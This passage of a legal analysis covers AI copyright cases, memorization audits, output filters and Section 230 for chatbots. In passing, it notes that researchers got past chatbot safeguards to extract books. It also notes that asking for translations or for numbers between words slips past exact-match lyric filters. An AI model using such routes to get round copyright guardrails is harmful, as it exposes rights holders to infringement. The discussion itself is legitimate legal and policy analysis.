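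The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*. It also found that OpenAI owed damages, in an amount still to be decided. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. In July 2026 the lower court ruled for GEMA again, in a case against the music-generation company Suno over six songs. It compared Suno's model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some detail but still holds a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

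The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain (Tobitt, 2025). It still argued that the model was an "infringing copy," which a company may not import into Britain or distribute there. On November 4, 2025, the High Court rejected that claim. The judge accepted that an infringing copy could be intangible (Mondaq, *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims*), but she found that Stable Diffusion's weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy" (quoted in Barry Sookman, *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty*, 2025).

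Getty received permission to appeal in December 2025. It argues that a model can be an infringing copy even if it does not contain a copy of the work. The Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The two rulings differ partly because the evidence differed. Grünecker's *AI and Copyright Law* points out that Getty apparently failed to show that Stable Diffusion produced nearly identical copies of its pictures, while GEMA had ChatGPT's versions of the lyrics. Since 2023, researchers have been able to extract some training images from Stable Diffusion, so another claimant might bring a stronger case. But the London judge's wording is broad, and if the Court of Appeal endorses it, better evidence may not help.

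The EU's highest court may not settle the matter soon. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich judges had said a pending Hungarian case against Google would clarify the law. The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on November 3, advised the court to decline to answer the questions about training because nothing showed that Google had trained on the plaintiff's articles. This advice does not bind the court. Szpunar does think a chatbot can sometimes infringe publishers' rights when it retrieves news articles and reuses them in its answers, but that claim does not depend on memorization.

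### The American position

American courts have rejected the broader theory that a model is an unlawful adaptation of everything in its training data. In an early ruling in the Meta case, Judge Chhabria called that argument "nonsensical." The theory failed because an adaptation has to resemble the original, and most models do not resemble most of the books they were trained on. This reasoning leaves open a narrower claim about a specific work that a specific model has memorized. The U.S. Copyright Office said in 2025 that model weights can be copies, but it cited no court decision in support.

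Lemley and Cooper predict that courts will decide whether a model contains a copy of a work by how easily someone can extract it. Under that test, Llama 3.1 70B probably contains a copy of *Harry Potter* and probably does not contain one of *Sandman Slim*. They dislike this result as policy and would prefer a law based only on outputs. Lemley has represented Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, although he says he had no clients in this area as of July 2026. The prediction does not obviously favor those companies, since at least one of Meta's models would count as a copy of several well-known books.

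Even a model that contains a copy may be lawful in the United States. The developer could argue fair use, especially if the memorized text helps the model write new material and never reaches users. It could also argue that the copying is trivial because nobody can extract the text in practice. Courts have used similar reasoning to excuse films that briefly show a work in the background, but they have not yet applied it to a model.

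### What each answer does to audits

If the model is a copy, a filter leaves p unchanged, just as it does for claims over training copies. Reducing memorization during training does lower p. The best-known method is deduplication, in which software finds repeated passages in the training data and removes the extras. A memorization audit shows whether this worked and which books the model still memorizes.

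The audit is most useful while the developer can still change the data and train again, because removing a book from a finished model is very difficult and may damage the model's other abilities. A trial run on a small model would tend to understate the problem, because larger models memorize more. Deduplicating the training data cannot eliminate memorization, so a developer that audits honestly should expect to find some memorized text.

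Auditing a model against one large collection of books looks affordable. Cooper and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments in 394 days of computing on a single graphics processor, or about three hours per experiment. At that rate, testing one model on all of Books3 would take about 600,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that would cost $1.2 million, and more for the largest models. But Books3 is only a small fraction of what Meta used to train Llama, and Lemley and Cooper consider it infeasible to test a model on all of its training data.

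Whether the audit saves the developer money depends on the size of the awards. Suppose an audit and deduplication together cost $5 million and cut the number of memorized books from 1,000 to 200, and each memorized book has a 50 percent chance of leading to a payment. At $3,000 per book, roughly the figure in the Anthropic settlement, the developer saves an expected 800 × 0.5 × $3,000, or $1.2 million, which is less than the work costs. At $30,000 per book, it saves $12 million, more than twice the cost. These savings would shrink if the audit report later helped plaintiffs prove their case.

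The 50 percent figure may be too high for most authors. Cooper and colleagues argue that memorization varies so much between books that authors could not easily sue as a class. Each author would have to show that a particular model had memorized their book, which costs money and may require access to the model. Large rights holders such as GEMA can afford that, but a novelist usually cannot. A rule that treats models as copies might therefore encourage developers to remove famous songs and bestsellers while doing little about obscure books.

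If only outputs can infringe, a good filter may be enough to avoid liability, and an audit for memorized text loses much of its value. The developer could still use the audit to learn which works are most important to filter. But a developer that has the text of those works could block long matches to all of them without knowing which ones its model had memorized. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the filter, so developers of these models would still have a reason to reduce memorization during training.

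The test that Lemley and Cooper expect lies somewhere in between. Under that test, a developer would benefit from making works harder to extract, and an audit measures almost exactly what a court would want to know. Filters could also help the developer argue that nobody can reach the memorized text. But extraction methods keep improving, so a model that passes an audit when it is new may fail an audit two years later even if its weights have not changed. The developer therefore cannot be sure how much testing will be enough.

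### What destroying a model would cost

American law allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies, and The New York Times has asked for this in its suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. Lemley and Cooper think courts have good reasons to refuse, such as the harm to everyone who uses a model lawfully. But even a small chance of such an order could outweigh a developer's other considerations. If replacing a model and covering the lost revenue cost $500 million, a 2 percent chance of destruction would add $10 million to expected liability.

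The threat of destruction may still give developers little reason to make partial improvements. When damages are set per work, a developer saves money for each memorized book it removes. But if a court orders the model destroyed, D is the value of the whole model, whether it contains 1,000 memorized books or 200. Removing 800 of them saves money only if it makes a judge less likely to grant the order, and a developer cannot realistically remove them all. It may do better to buy licenses from the copyright owners most likely to sue, or to pay them to drop the request for destruction.

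Developers of open-weight models face a different risk. Cooper and colleagues suppose that people have downloaded Llama 3.1 70B a million times, and each download could count as an unlawful distribution of *Harry Potter*. Because statutory damages are per work, Meta would not face a million awards, but the downloads could push the award toward the top of the range. A court could order Meta to stop offering the model but could not easily recover the copies already on other people's computers.

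The Munich order is narrower than an order to destroy the model, but complying with it is still difficult. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI may need some combination of filters, licenses and retraining. Of these, only a license or retraining would address the lyrics stored in the weights. OpenAI might also avoid the storage part of the order by serving German users from computers abroad. That would cost money without removing any lyrics from the model, and OpenAI would still need a filter to keep the lyrics out of answers in Germany.

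## Do filters that block copied text reduce a developer's legal exposure?

A developer that cannot remove every memorized passage from a model can still try to filter those passages from its outputs. How much this reduces the developer's legal exposure depends partly on the filter and partly on whether the law treats the developer or the user as the one who makes the copy. Who makes the copy is still an open question in the leading American cases.

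### How a copied-text filter works

The most literal kind of filter compares the model's answer with an index of protected text. To build the index, the developer gathers the works it wants to protect, converts them to lowercase and removes punctuation, so that trivial differences don't prevent a match. Software then cuts each work into overlapping runs of, say, eight words. A 300-word song yields 293 runs, starting with words 1 to 8, words 2 to 9, and so on. The software turns each run into a short numerical code, called a hash, which is quick to look up.

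When the model writes an answer, the filter splits it into overlapping eight-word runs in the same way and looks up each one. One match means little, because two people can easily write the same eight words by chance. Twenty matches in a row mean the answer has reproduced 27 consecutive words. If the matches pass a threshold set by the developer, the filter cuts the answer off, makes the model generate a new one or substitutes a refusal. Chatbots usually display text as the model writes it, so the filter has to hold back the latest words to keep the user from seeing the start of a copied passage.

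Developers also train models to refuse requests for long protected passages and to offer a summary instead. This training needs no index of protected works, so it can cover a song that nobody listed. But a model trained this way does not always refuse, and researchers who extracted books from commercial chatbots got past the safeguards of two such models.

A blocklist works earlier, discarding pages from listed websites when the developer collects training data. OpenAI says it used one to filter out the domains of the news publishers now suing it, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), a summary on a website that tracks AI copyright cases. A blocklist misses articles reposted on unlisted sites, and it does not remove text that a model has already memorized.

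### What filters miss and what they block by mistake

An index matches only exact wording. If a user asks for a song translated into French, or asks the model to put a number between every two words, the answer shares no eight-word run with the original and the filter finds nothing. Copyright covers more than exact wording, so an answer can pass the filter and still lead to a lawsuit. A translation generally needs the owner's permission, and a close paraphrase can infringe too.

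The filter also blocks lawful uses. A student who wants a verse to analyze may be entitled to it as fair use, but matching software can't detect the student's purpose. The index can also contain text that nobody owns. If a recent novel in the index quotes the King James Bible, the index includes those verses too unless someone removes them. Raising the threshold reduces such mistakes but lets longer extracts through. Thirty words are a trivial part of a novel but may be the whole chorus of a song, so a developer probably needs different thresholds for different kinds of work.

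### Filtering in the Bartz ruling

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, filtering helped the company mainly by keeping infringing outputs out of the case. Judge Alsup's ruling describes software between users and the model that filtered both requests and answers. Alsup wrote that the authors suing Anthropic would have had a different case if infringing copies had reached users, which they did not allege. He did not hold that a developer must filter its outputs, or that filtering makes training fair use. Still, without infringing outputs, the authors had no output claim to bring and less evidence that Claude could replace their books.

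The music publishers Universal, Concord and ABKCO have tried to use that gap in a separate suit against Anthropic. They say the plaintiffs in the Anthropic and Meta book cases showed no infringing output, whereas the publishers have examples of it for all 499 songs in their suit, according to PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026).

### The guardrail agreement in Concord v. Anthropic

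The publishers sued Anthropic in October 2023 and soon asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. They asked the court, in part, to make Anthropic keep its existing "guardrails," the company's name for the measures that stop Claude from reproducing protected text. Judge Eumi Lee strongly recommended that the two sides settle that part themselves, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Parties agree to stipulation Anthropic maintains "already implemented Guardrails"* (2024).

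Concord Music Group and Anthropic's *Stipulation and [Proposed] Order Regarding Preliminary Injunction Motion* (2025) sets out the terms:

- Anthropic must keep the guardrails on its current models and apply consistent ones to new models and products.
- It may change them only if the changes do not materially reduce how well they work.
- The publishers may notify Anthropic in writing if lyrics are getting through. Anthropic must then investigate and either explain how and when it will fix the problem or say clearly that it will not.
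- The court can enforce the agreement, and neither side admits fault.

The agreement made a voluntary filter a legal duty, which cost the company little extra because it already had the filter. In return, the agreement resolved one of the publishers' requests for an injunction. Lee denied the rest in March 2025 because money could compensate for any harm, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic seeks partial dismissal in music publishers' $3B lyrics suit* (2026).

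The publishers have since used the guardrails against Anthropic. Despite the clause about fault, Universal said the measures amounted to "effectively acknowledging the merits of our claims" (Music Business Worldwide, *Universal Music, Concord Music, ABKCO welcome court-approved guardrails in Anthropic AI dispute*). In their March 2026 motion for summary judgment, the publishers say that Anthropic added copyright guardrails only after they sued. But in their 2025 complaint, they alleged that Anthropic had guardrails before the suit and offered this as evidence that it knew about the copying.

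In the *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, issued on October 6, 2025, Judge Lee of the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it plausible that Anthropic knew of specific infringements by users. Lee relied on the publishers' allegations that Anthropic was notified each time a request for lyrics triggered its guardrails, and that it studied cases in which the guardrails had failed. Anthropic called the allegations untrue, but the judge had to accept them at that stage. A developer reading the order could conclude that keeping good logs of its filter creates evidence against it, and that it would have less to hand over if it didn't monitor for infringement.

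Lee has not yet decided whether Anthropic infringed. She heard argument on October 21, 2026, and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics, which mix material from existing songs, might be fair use, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a further hearing on October 30, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output at issue, as Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports. If only near-exact copies infringe, a filter that checks output against an index can catch most of the text Anthropic might be liable for, but it would miss much of that text if mash-ups and imitations infringe too.

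If a filter leaves plaintiffs with no examples of infringing output, the developer may be able to end an output claim before discovery on it becomes expensive. Anthropic has sought to have output claims dismissed in two newer lawsuits. In January 2026 the same publishers filed a second suit, over more than 20,000 songs. Anthropic asked Lee to dismiss the suit's output claim, arguing that the complaint "lacks even a single example of any allegedly infringing output," Music Business Worldwide reports. On November 4 Lee dismissed claims in that suit but allowed the publishers to amend them, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*. Anthropic had not asked her to dismiss the claims over training and pirated downloads, so those presumably continue. In a third suit, by the music company BMG, Anthropic has asked Lee to dismiss the output claim for newer Claude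 models, and a hearing is set for February 24, 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks the court to dismiss BMG's lyrics-output claim* (2026).

### Twenty-four copies in 20 million conversations

On October 23, 2026, OpenAI told the court in New York that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in a sample of 20 million ChatGPT conversations, the number of logs the court had ordered it to produce. PayAuthors reports that OpenAI also said the publishers' experts had found similarly tiny rates.

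Twenty-four in 20 million is 1.2 per million. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million, even if the sample was random. The count also depends on how long a match must be before the expert calls it a reproduction.

Even a low rate of copying can produce many copies. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT handles a billion conversations a day. At a rate of 1.2 per million, 1,200 conversations a day would contain a copied passage, or 438,000 a year.

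If a day's 1,200 copies came from 1,200 different works, all eligible for statutory damages, the usual range of $750 to $30,000 per work would total $900,000 to $36 million, or up to $180 million if the infringement was willful. If all 1,200 came from the same article, the court would make a single award of at most $150,000. These figures also assume that every copy infringes and that the owners find out and sue.

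Because courts award damages per work rather than per copy, a filter can stop most copies and still reduce the total award only a little. Suppose the 438,000 copies a year are spread at random over 10,000 works, an average of about 44 copies each. The table shows how many works would still reach a user at least once and the minimum total award that would result.

| Share of copies the filter stops | Copies that still reach users | Works copied at least once | Minimum statutory damages |
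|---|---|---|---|
| None | 438,000 | 10,000 | $7.5 million |
| 90% | 43,800 | about 9,900 | $7.4 million |
| 99% | 4,380 | about 3,500 | $2.7 million |
| 99.9% | 438 | about 430 | $0.3 million |

A filter that stops 90 percent of the copies reduces the minimum damages by only about 1 percent. It would probably help more in practice, since owners are less likely to find rare copies and a court may choose a lower award when there are few of them. The developer gains most by protecting particular works completely. Filtering against an index of a whole song catalog prevents word-for-word copying of nearly all the songs, whereas a model trained to refuse, but which fails once in a hundred tries, may still copy many of them at least once.

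The news publishers respond with an argument that does not depend on the rate of copying. In their brief of the same day, they argue that OpenAI and Microsoft copied whole articles to deliver news to readers, the same purpose the originals serve, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026). They object to training and to retrieval, in which a chatbot looks up current articles and bases its answer on them. If a reader gets the news from a summary and never visits the newspaper's site, a filter for exact copies does not prevent the loss. The publishers also argue that the defendants have the burden of proof on market harm.

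The two sides also disagree about whether statutory damages apply to each article. The Copyright Act counts all the parts of a compilation as one work. If a court treated a newspaper edition with 200 articles as a compilation, the usual maximum for copying all of it would be $30,000, compared with $6 million if each article counted separately. Judge Stein has not ruled on any of this.

### Who makes the copy?

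Someone infringes copyright directly only if their own conduct causes the copying, a requirement lawyers call volitional conduct. When a model outputs a protected lyric in response to a user's request, the user and the developer can each argue that the other caused the copying.

Anthropic argues that the person who prompts Claude is the direct infringer. A photocopier is a rough comparison, since its manufacturer does not choose what the customer copies. According to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026), Anthropic also says that the publishers' own agents prompted many of the outputs in the case, and that it has long used guardrails against reproducing lyrics and later strengthened them.

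Concord Music Group's *Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed a month earlier, argues that Anthropic acted volitionally because it selected the training texts and set in motion the copying and distribution of lyrics to users. The publishers say Claude also produced their lyrics in response to dozens of indirect requests. If the user were the infringer, people who never asked for a protected song would be liable for receiving one. The publishers cite earlier rulings that a copy delivered to a plaintiff's investigator still counts as infringement.

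The publishers' argument is stronger for indirect requests, where the user did not choose the song, while Anthropic's is stronger when a user deliberately works around a safeguard. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) explains that AI agents make the user's role even harder to establish. In its example, a user asks for a report on market trends, and the agent sends out other agents that copy protected material. The user's request is too general to count as an act of copying, and the developer can say that it sold a general-purpose tool.

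A filter directly lowers the developer's expected liability if the developer counts as the copier, because the developer is then liable for each protected work its product delivers unless it has a defense such as fair use. If the user counts as the copier, the developer is liable only if the law holds it responsible for the user's copying.

### What Cox v. Sony changed

On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court made that second kind of liability much harder to prove. The case concerned Cox Communications, an internet provider whose customers shared pirated music. In 2013 and 2014, Sony and other record companies sent Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying the accounts involved. Cox closed only 32 accounts for repeated infringement but hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

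All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for its customers' copying. The ruling departs from more than 50 years of lower-court decisions, which held a company liable for contributory infringement if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it (Ochoa, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, 2026). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, required proof that the company intended people to use its service to infringe. Copyright owners can prove this intent only by showing that the company actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to infringement, meaning the service has no substantial lawful use. AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports the same holding.

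A general chatbot has substantial lawful uses, and few developers advertise theirs as a way to copy lyrics. A developer that knows some users extract protected text but does nothing is therefore unlikely to be liable for contributory infringement. PayAuthors reports that the music publishers dropped their contributory and vicarious liability claims against Anthropic less than four weeks after the ruling. The ruling may explain the timing.

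In a separate opinion, Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, warned that internet providers no longer face any realistic chance of such liability, whether or not they act against infringement. If the same is true of AI developers, *Cox* removes one reason to filter, because q for contributory claims falls close to zero and a filter can do little to reduce the expected cost of those claims.

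Several other reasons to filter survive the ruling:

- **Direct infringement.** *Cox* has no bearing on a claim that the developer itself makes the copy. The publishers now rely on this claim for outputs in their first suit.
- **Vicarious liability.** A company can be liable if it is able to stop an infringement, fails to do so and profits directly from it. The Supreme Court left this rule alone. A lower court had cleared Cox on this point because its customers paid a flat fee whatever they did online. Lee, by contrast, allowed the claim against Anthropic to proceed in 2025, partly because the publishers alleged that it earned money each time someone requested their lyrics. A developer that charges for each request may therefore have more to gain from filtering than one that sells flat-rate subscriptions.
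- **Evidence of intent.** In a 2005 case against the file-sharing company Grokster, the Supreme Court counted the lack of any filtering tools as evidence that the defendants wanted people to infringe, though it said this would not be enough alone. In *Cox*, the majority pointed to the company's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had discouraged infringement. A filter can serve the same purpose.

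*Cox* may remove a reason not to filter. Under the old rule, a filter's logs could help prove the knowledge that made a developer liable, as the publishers argued against Anthropic. Knowledge alone is no longer enough, so a developer can keep those logs with less fear of a contributory claim. The logs could still hurt the developer in a direct infringement case, where evidence that it knew about the copying might help a plaintiff prove willfulness and so raise D, the size of the payment.

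### The safe harbor for websites

Congress took a different approach to websites that store what their users post. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 protects such a host from damages if it meets certain conditions. The host must remove infringing material promptly once it learns of the infringement or receives a proper notice from the copyright owner. It must also have a reasonable policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.

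These conditions give a host a fairly clear task and a clear reward for doing it. But they reward responding to complaints, and the Act expressly does not require a host to monitor its service for infringement, so a website can qualify without installing a filter.

The protection is a poor fit for chatbots because it covers material that users store on a service, whereas a model generates its answers from training data that the developer chose. There may also be no file to remove. If a model has memorized a song, the closest equivalent to a takedown is adding the song to the filter's index, which leaves the text in the model's weights.

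The Concord agreement includes part of this procedure, since the publishers can send a notice and Anthropic must investigate. But Anthropic received no protection from damages in return. It can respond to every notice and still owe money for lyrics that got past its filters, so it gains much less from acting quickly than a website does.

### From copied text to private data and dangerous advice

Models can memorize phone numbers and passwords as well as lyrics, and some of the tools that block copied text can also stop private data from leaking. A filter can compare each answer with an index of a company's confidential records, or look for recognizable patterns such as 16-digit card numbers. The index can store hashes instead of the records, although hashes of short items like phone numbers are easy to reverse by trying every possibility. The filter can also miss a phone number spelled out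 in words or wrongly block a company's public helpline number.

Checking outputs against a library of protected songs does not help catch dangerous advice, which has no fixed wording to match. A chatbot can encourage a suicidal user in sentences that nobody has written before. The same sentence about the dose of a medicine may be harmless to a nurse and dangerous to someone who has just described wanting to die, so a filter has to judge meaning across the whole conversation. Developers use separate models, called classifiers, for this, and must train them on examples of dangerous conversations.

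A developer that has built a copyright filter already has software that can hold back an answer before the user sees it, and staff who test that software on each new model. The developer can add a self-harm classifier to the same system for less than it would cost to start from scratch, but copyright law gives it no reason to pay for the classifier.

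## Does Section 230 protect what a chatbot writes?

No appeals court appears to have decided whether Section 230 covers text that a chatbot writes. If it does, it could defeat many of the non-copyright claims, mostly under state law, that give developers their legal reason to block defamatory or dangerous answers. Section 230 doesn't affect copyright suits, because it exempts intellectual property law.

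### The lawsuit that made moderation risky

In 1994 an anonymous user posted on a message board run by Prodigy, an early online service, accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel. A publisher such as a newspaper can be liable for a libel it prints, whoever wrote it, while a distributor such as a bookstore is liable only if it knew or should have known about the libel. In 1991 a federal court had treated Prodigy's rival CompuServe as a distributor, because CompuServe did not review what appeared on its forums. Prodigy had content rules, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial judge held that this moderation made Prodigy a publisher.

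In the developer's calculation, moderating lowered the chance of harm (p) but raised the chance that Prodigy would have to pay (q) for any libel it missed. A service concerned only with cost might have stopped moderating. *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, repeats an earlier opinion's criticism that rulings like the one against Prodigy "created a perverse incentive not to moderate any offensive content." Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 to remove that incentive.

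### Two protections and a test

Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating an online service as "the publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." Someone libeled in a letter can recover damages from a newspaper that prints it, but not from a website that merely hosts it.

Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that removes material in good faith because it finds the material obscene, harassing or "otherwise objectionable." It mainly helps against people who object to a removal, such as a user whose post was taken down. Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley (2023) point out in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* that this protection applies no matter who created the material. A developer could therefore cite (c)(2) if a user sued over a blocked answer. It is much less clear that (c)(2) would help if a dangerous answer got through.

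The protection in (c)(1) covers only information from someone else. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information, so a website and its user can both be providers of the same text.

*Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), also from the Ninth Circuit, explains when a website is too involved in creating content to be protected. The website made people looking for housing state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. Housing advocates called this illegal discrimination. The court held that Section 230 did not cover the mandatory questions or the matching, because the website had contributed materially to the alleged illegality. Section 230 did cover a box where users could write whatever they liked, even if some of them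 wrote discriminatory comments.

In the opinion's example, a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its protection. But if it deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal an artwork, it has made an innocent message libelous and is liable for it. Under this test, a service can edit heavily and keep its protection as long as its edits don't make the text unlawful.

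### The case for protection

A chatbot's defenders can argue that it only rearranges other people's information at a user's request, because the model was trained on text that others wrote and produces nothing until someone prompts it. According to GZERO Media, Jess Miers, a lawyer at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, argued that users should bear the liability because the output depends "entirely upon whatever query or instructions its users may provide."

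Courts have protected some automated summaries. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), Google's preview of a web page ran together two unrelated court cases, placing a man's name right after a reference to indecency with a child. The Sixth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Google because all the words came from the page. A chatbot that looks up several web pages and condenses them does something similar. Under *Roommates.com*, judges should also resolve close cases in favor of the website.

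### The case against protection

An early version of ChatGPT falsely wrote that Mark Lemley had misappropriated trade secrets and been found liable for it. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?*, which Lemley co-wrote, suggests that the model associated his name with the subject because he had written academic articles about it. If nobody had made the accusation before, there was no other "information content provider" for Lemley to sue.

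Daily Journal cites the law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also build sentences from words and patterns they have encountered, and they are still liable for the defamatory ones. This is his answer to an argument developers might make, that the model only remixed what others wrote. The user's role doesn't help the developer much either, because someone who asks what crimes a professor has committed has not supplied the false accusation in the answer. The developer would have a better argument if a user wrote the accusation and asked the chatbot only to fix the grammar.

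The case against protection is therefore stronger than the case for it when a model composes a false statement, but weaker when the model repeats one. Henderson and colleagues place AI systems on a spectrum between these two. A system that only quotes other websites resembles a search engine and is likely to be protected. One that retrieves and paraphrases web pages is harder to classify, because it may add claims that the pages don't contain. A model that writes freely is unlikely to be protected in many cases.

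Even an exact quotation can fail the test. When asked what to do during a seizure, one system quoted a medical website's list of what *not* to do, presenting the website's warnings as advice.

Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, both oppose applying it to chatbots. Elizabeth Nolan Brown reports in *Does Section 230 Protect AI* that Cox considers a chatbot the speaker of its own answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that the law doesn't protect AI-written poetry and polemics because they go beyond selecting or digesting content. None of these statements binds a court. Cox and Wyden were speaking almost three decades after Congress passed the law. Gorsuch was questioning a lawyer in a case about YouTube's recommendations, and the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230.

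Congress has not settled the question. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill that would have denied AI companies the protection, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Fortune, 2025). The sponsors presented the bill as a clarification, so a developer could make only a weak argument that the proposal shows existing law does not already exclude chatbots.

### What courts have decided about generative AI

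*Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, finds that plaintiffs in the early chatbot cases have mostly relied on negligence, product liability and defamation, and that courts have often ruled without discussing Section 230. Those rulings leave open whether Section 230 would protect a developer that raises it.

The closest ruling on AI-written text concerns advertisements. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers used Facebook ads to lure them into buying a Chinese penny stock, and that Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool generated some of the ads' false text and images. On March 24, 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss the case under Section 230. He accepted that the tool would not have written the ads without the scammers' ideas, "but that language is still the creation of Meta," according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements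 to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog.

Seeborg decided a similar case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, the same day. Those plaintiffs said Meta's algorithms had spread scam ads, not that Meta had helped write them, and he held that Section 230 barred their claims. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, contrasts *Bouck* with an earlier ruling about X, which had used generative AI to moderate posts. All four rulings in the table come from the federal trial court in Northern California.

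| Case | What the software allegedly did | Did Section 230 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| *Forrest v. Meta* (2024) | Changed the look of ads to attract more users | Not at the pleading stage |
| *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024) | Moderated posts | Yes |
| *Bouck v. Meta* (March 2026) | Wrote text and made images for ads | Not at the pleading stage |
| *Suddeth v. Meta* (March 2026) | Spread ads that scammers had written | Yes |

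Seeborg still dismissed the *Bouck* case on June 11 because a federal statute bars most state-law class actions over false statements that lead people to buy securities. The plaintiffs had avoided Section 230 by arguing that Meta helped write the false statements, but that argument brought their case under the statute. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) adds that the March ruling assumed the allegations were true and does not bind other courts.

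The next test of Section 230 may involve image generators. Three Tennessee teenagers sued Elon Musk's company xAI, alleging that its Grok chatbot had turned photos of them into sexual abuse material. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the case as a possible test of the law. A judge has also refused to pause or transfer a separate class action by women over Grok deepfakes, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In such suits, the model makes the new image, even if a user supplies the original photo.

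### Anderson v. TikTok

The Third Circuit narrowed Section 230 in August 2024, in a case that did not involve generative AI. Ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after attempting the "Blackout Challenge," in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok's algorithm had recommended a video of the challenge to her. A trial judge dismissed her mother's suit, ruling that Section 230 protected TikTok because its users had made the videos.

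The appeals court revived part of the suit. It reasoned that TikTok's selection of videos for each user was TikTok's own expression, and that (c)(1) protects a service only from liability for other people's expression. The court said the result might have been different if Nylah had searched for the video herself.

*Anderson* strengthens the case that Section 230 does not protect chatbots, because if choosing someone else's video is a company's own speech, composing a new paragraph almost certainly is too. A search engine differs from a chatbot in that it leads the user to something another person made, although a developer could point out that both respond to a request.

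Other courts disagree with *Anderson*. Quinn Emanuel cites a 2025 ruling by the Fourth Circuit and another by a New York state appeals court, both of which protected recommendation algorithms. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) describes a three-way split among the federal appeals courts that only the Supreme Court can resolve.

*Anderson* could also revive the incentive not to moderate, which Congress tried to eliminate. Removing posts, like recommending them, selects what users see. If any selection makes the result a company's own speech, a website that removes dangerous videos could become liable for those it misses, much as Prodigy did. The Third Circuit ruled only on recommendations, so a court would have to extend its reasoning to reach this result.

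### A defense that may succeed only after trial

On August 10, 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 is a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit. Immunity from suit is a right to avoid trial, so a defendant who has it can usually appeal as soon as a judge refuses to dismiss the case. With only a defense to liability, a defendant normally has to wait until the case is over to appeal.

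Meta wanted to appeal immediately in litigation that combines thousands of suits over the design of Facebook and Instagram. It relied on Section 230's words "No cause of action may be brought," which appear alongside a ban on imposing liability under inconsistent state law. The court replied that Congress may have repeated itself to be thorough. It said Congress is explicit when it wants to prevent a trial, as in a law on charitable annuities that includes "the right not to bear the cost, burden, and risk of discovery and trial." The Tenth Circuit had also concluded, in 2016, that Section 230 does not give defendants a right to avoid trial.

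Mike Masnick, writing in Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually* (2026), argues that the court took away the law's main benefit, which is ending weak cases early so that the threat of legal bills doesn't force websites to remove lawful speech. He also cites Jeff Kosseff, a historian of Section 230, who says that Congress added the disputed words specifically to prevent litigation. But EPIC, a privacy group that filed a brief in the case, stresses that if defendants could appeal every adverse ruling immediately, they could make lawsuits longer and more expensive for the people suing them.

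The ruling is narrower than Masnick suggests, because a trial judge can still dismiss a case under Section 230 at the start. A defendant can also ask the trial judge for permission to appeal early, although Meta tried this once and the judge refused. The extra cost falls on defendants whose trial judge wrongly rejects the defense.

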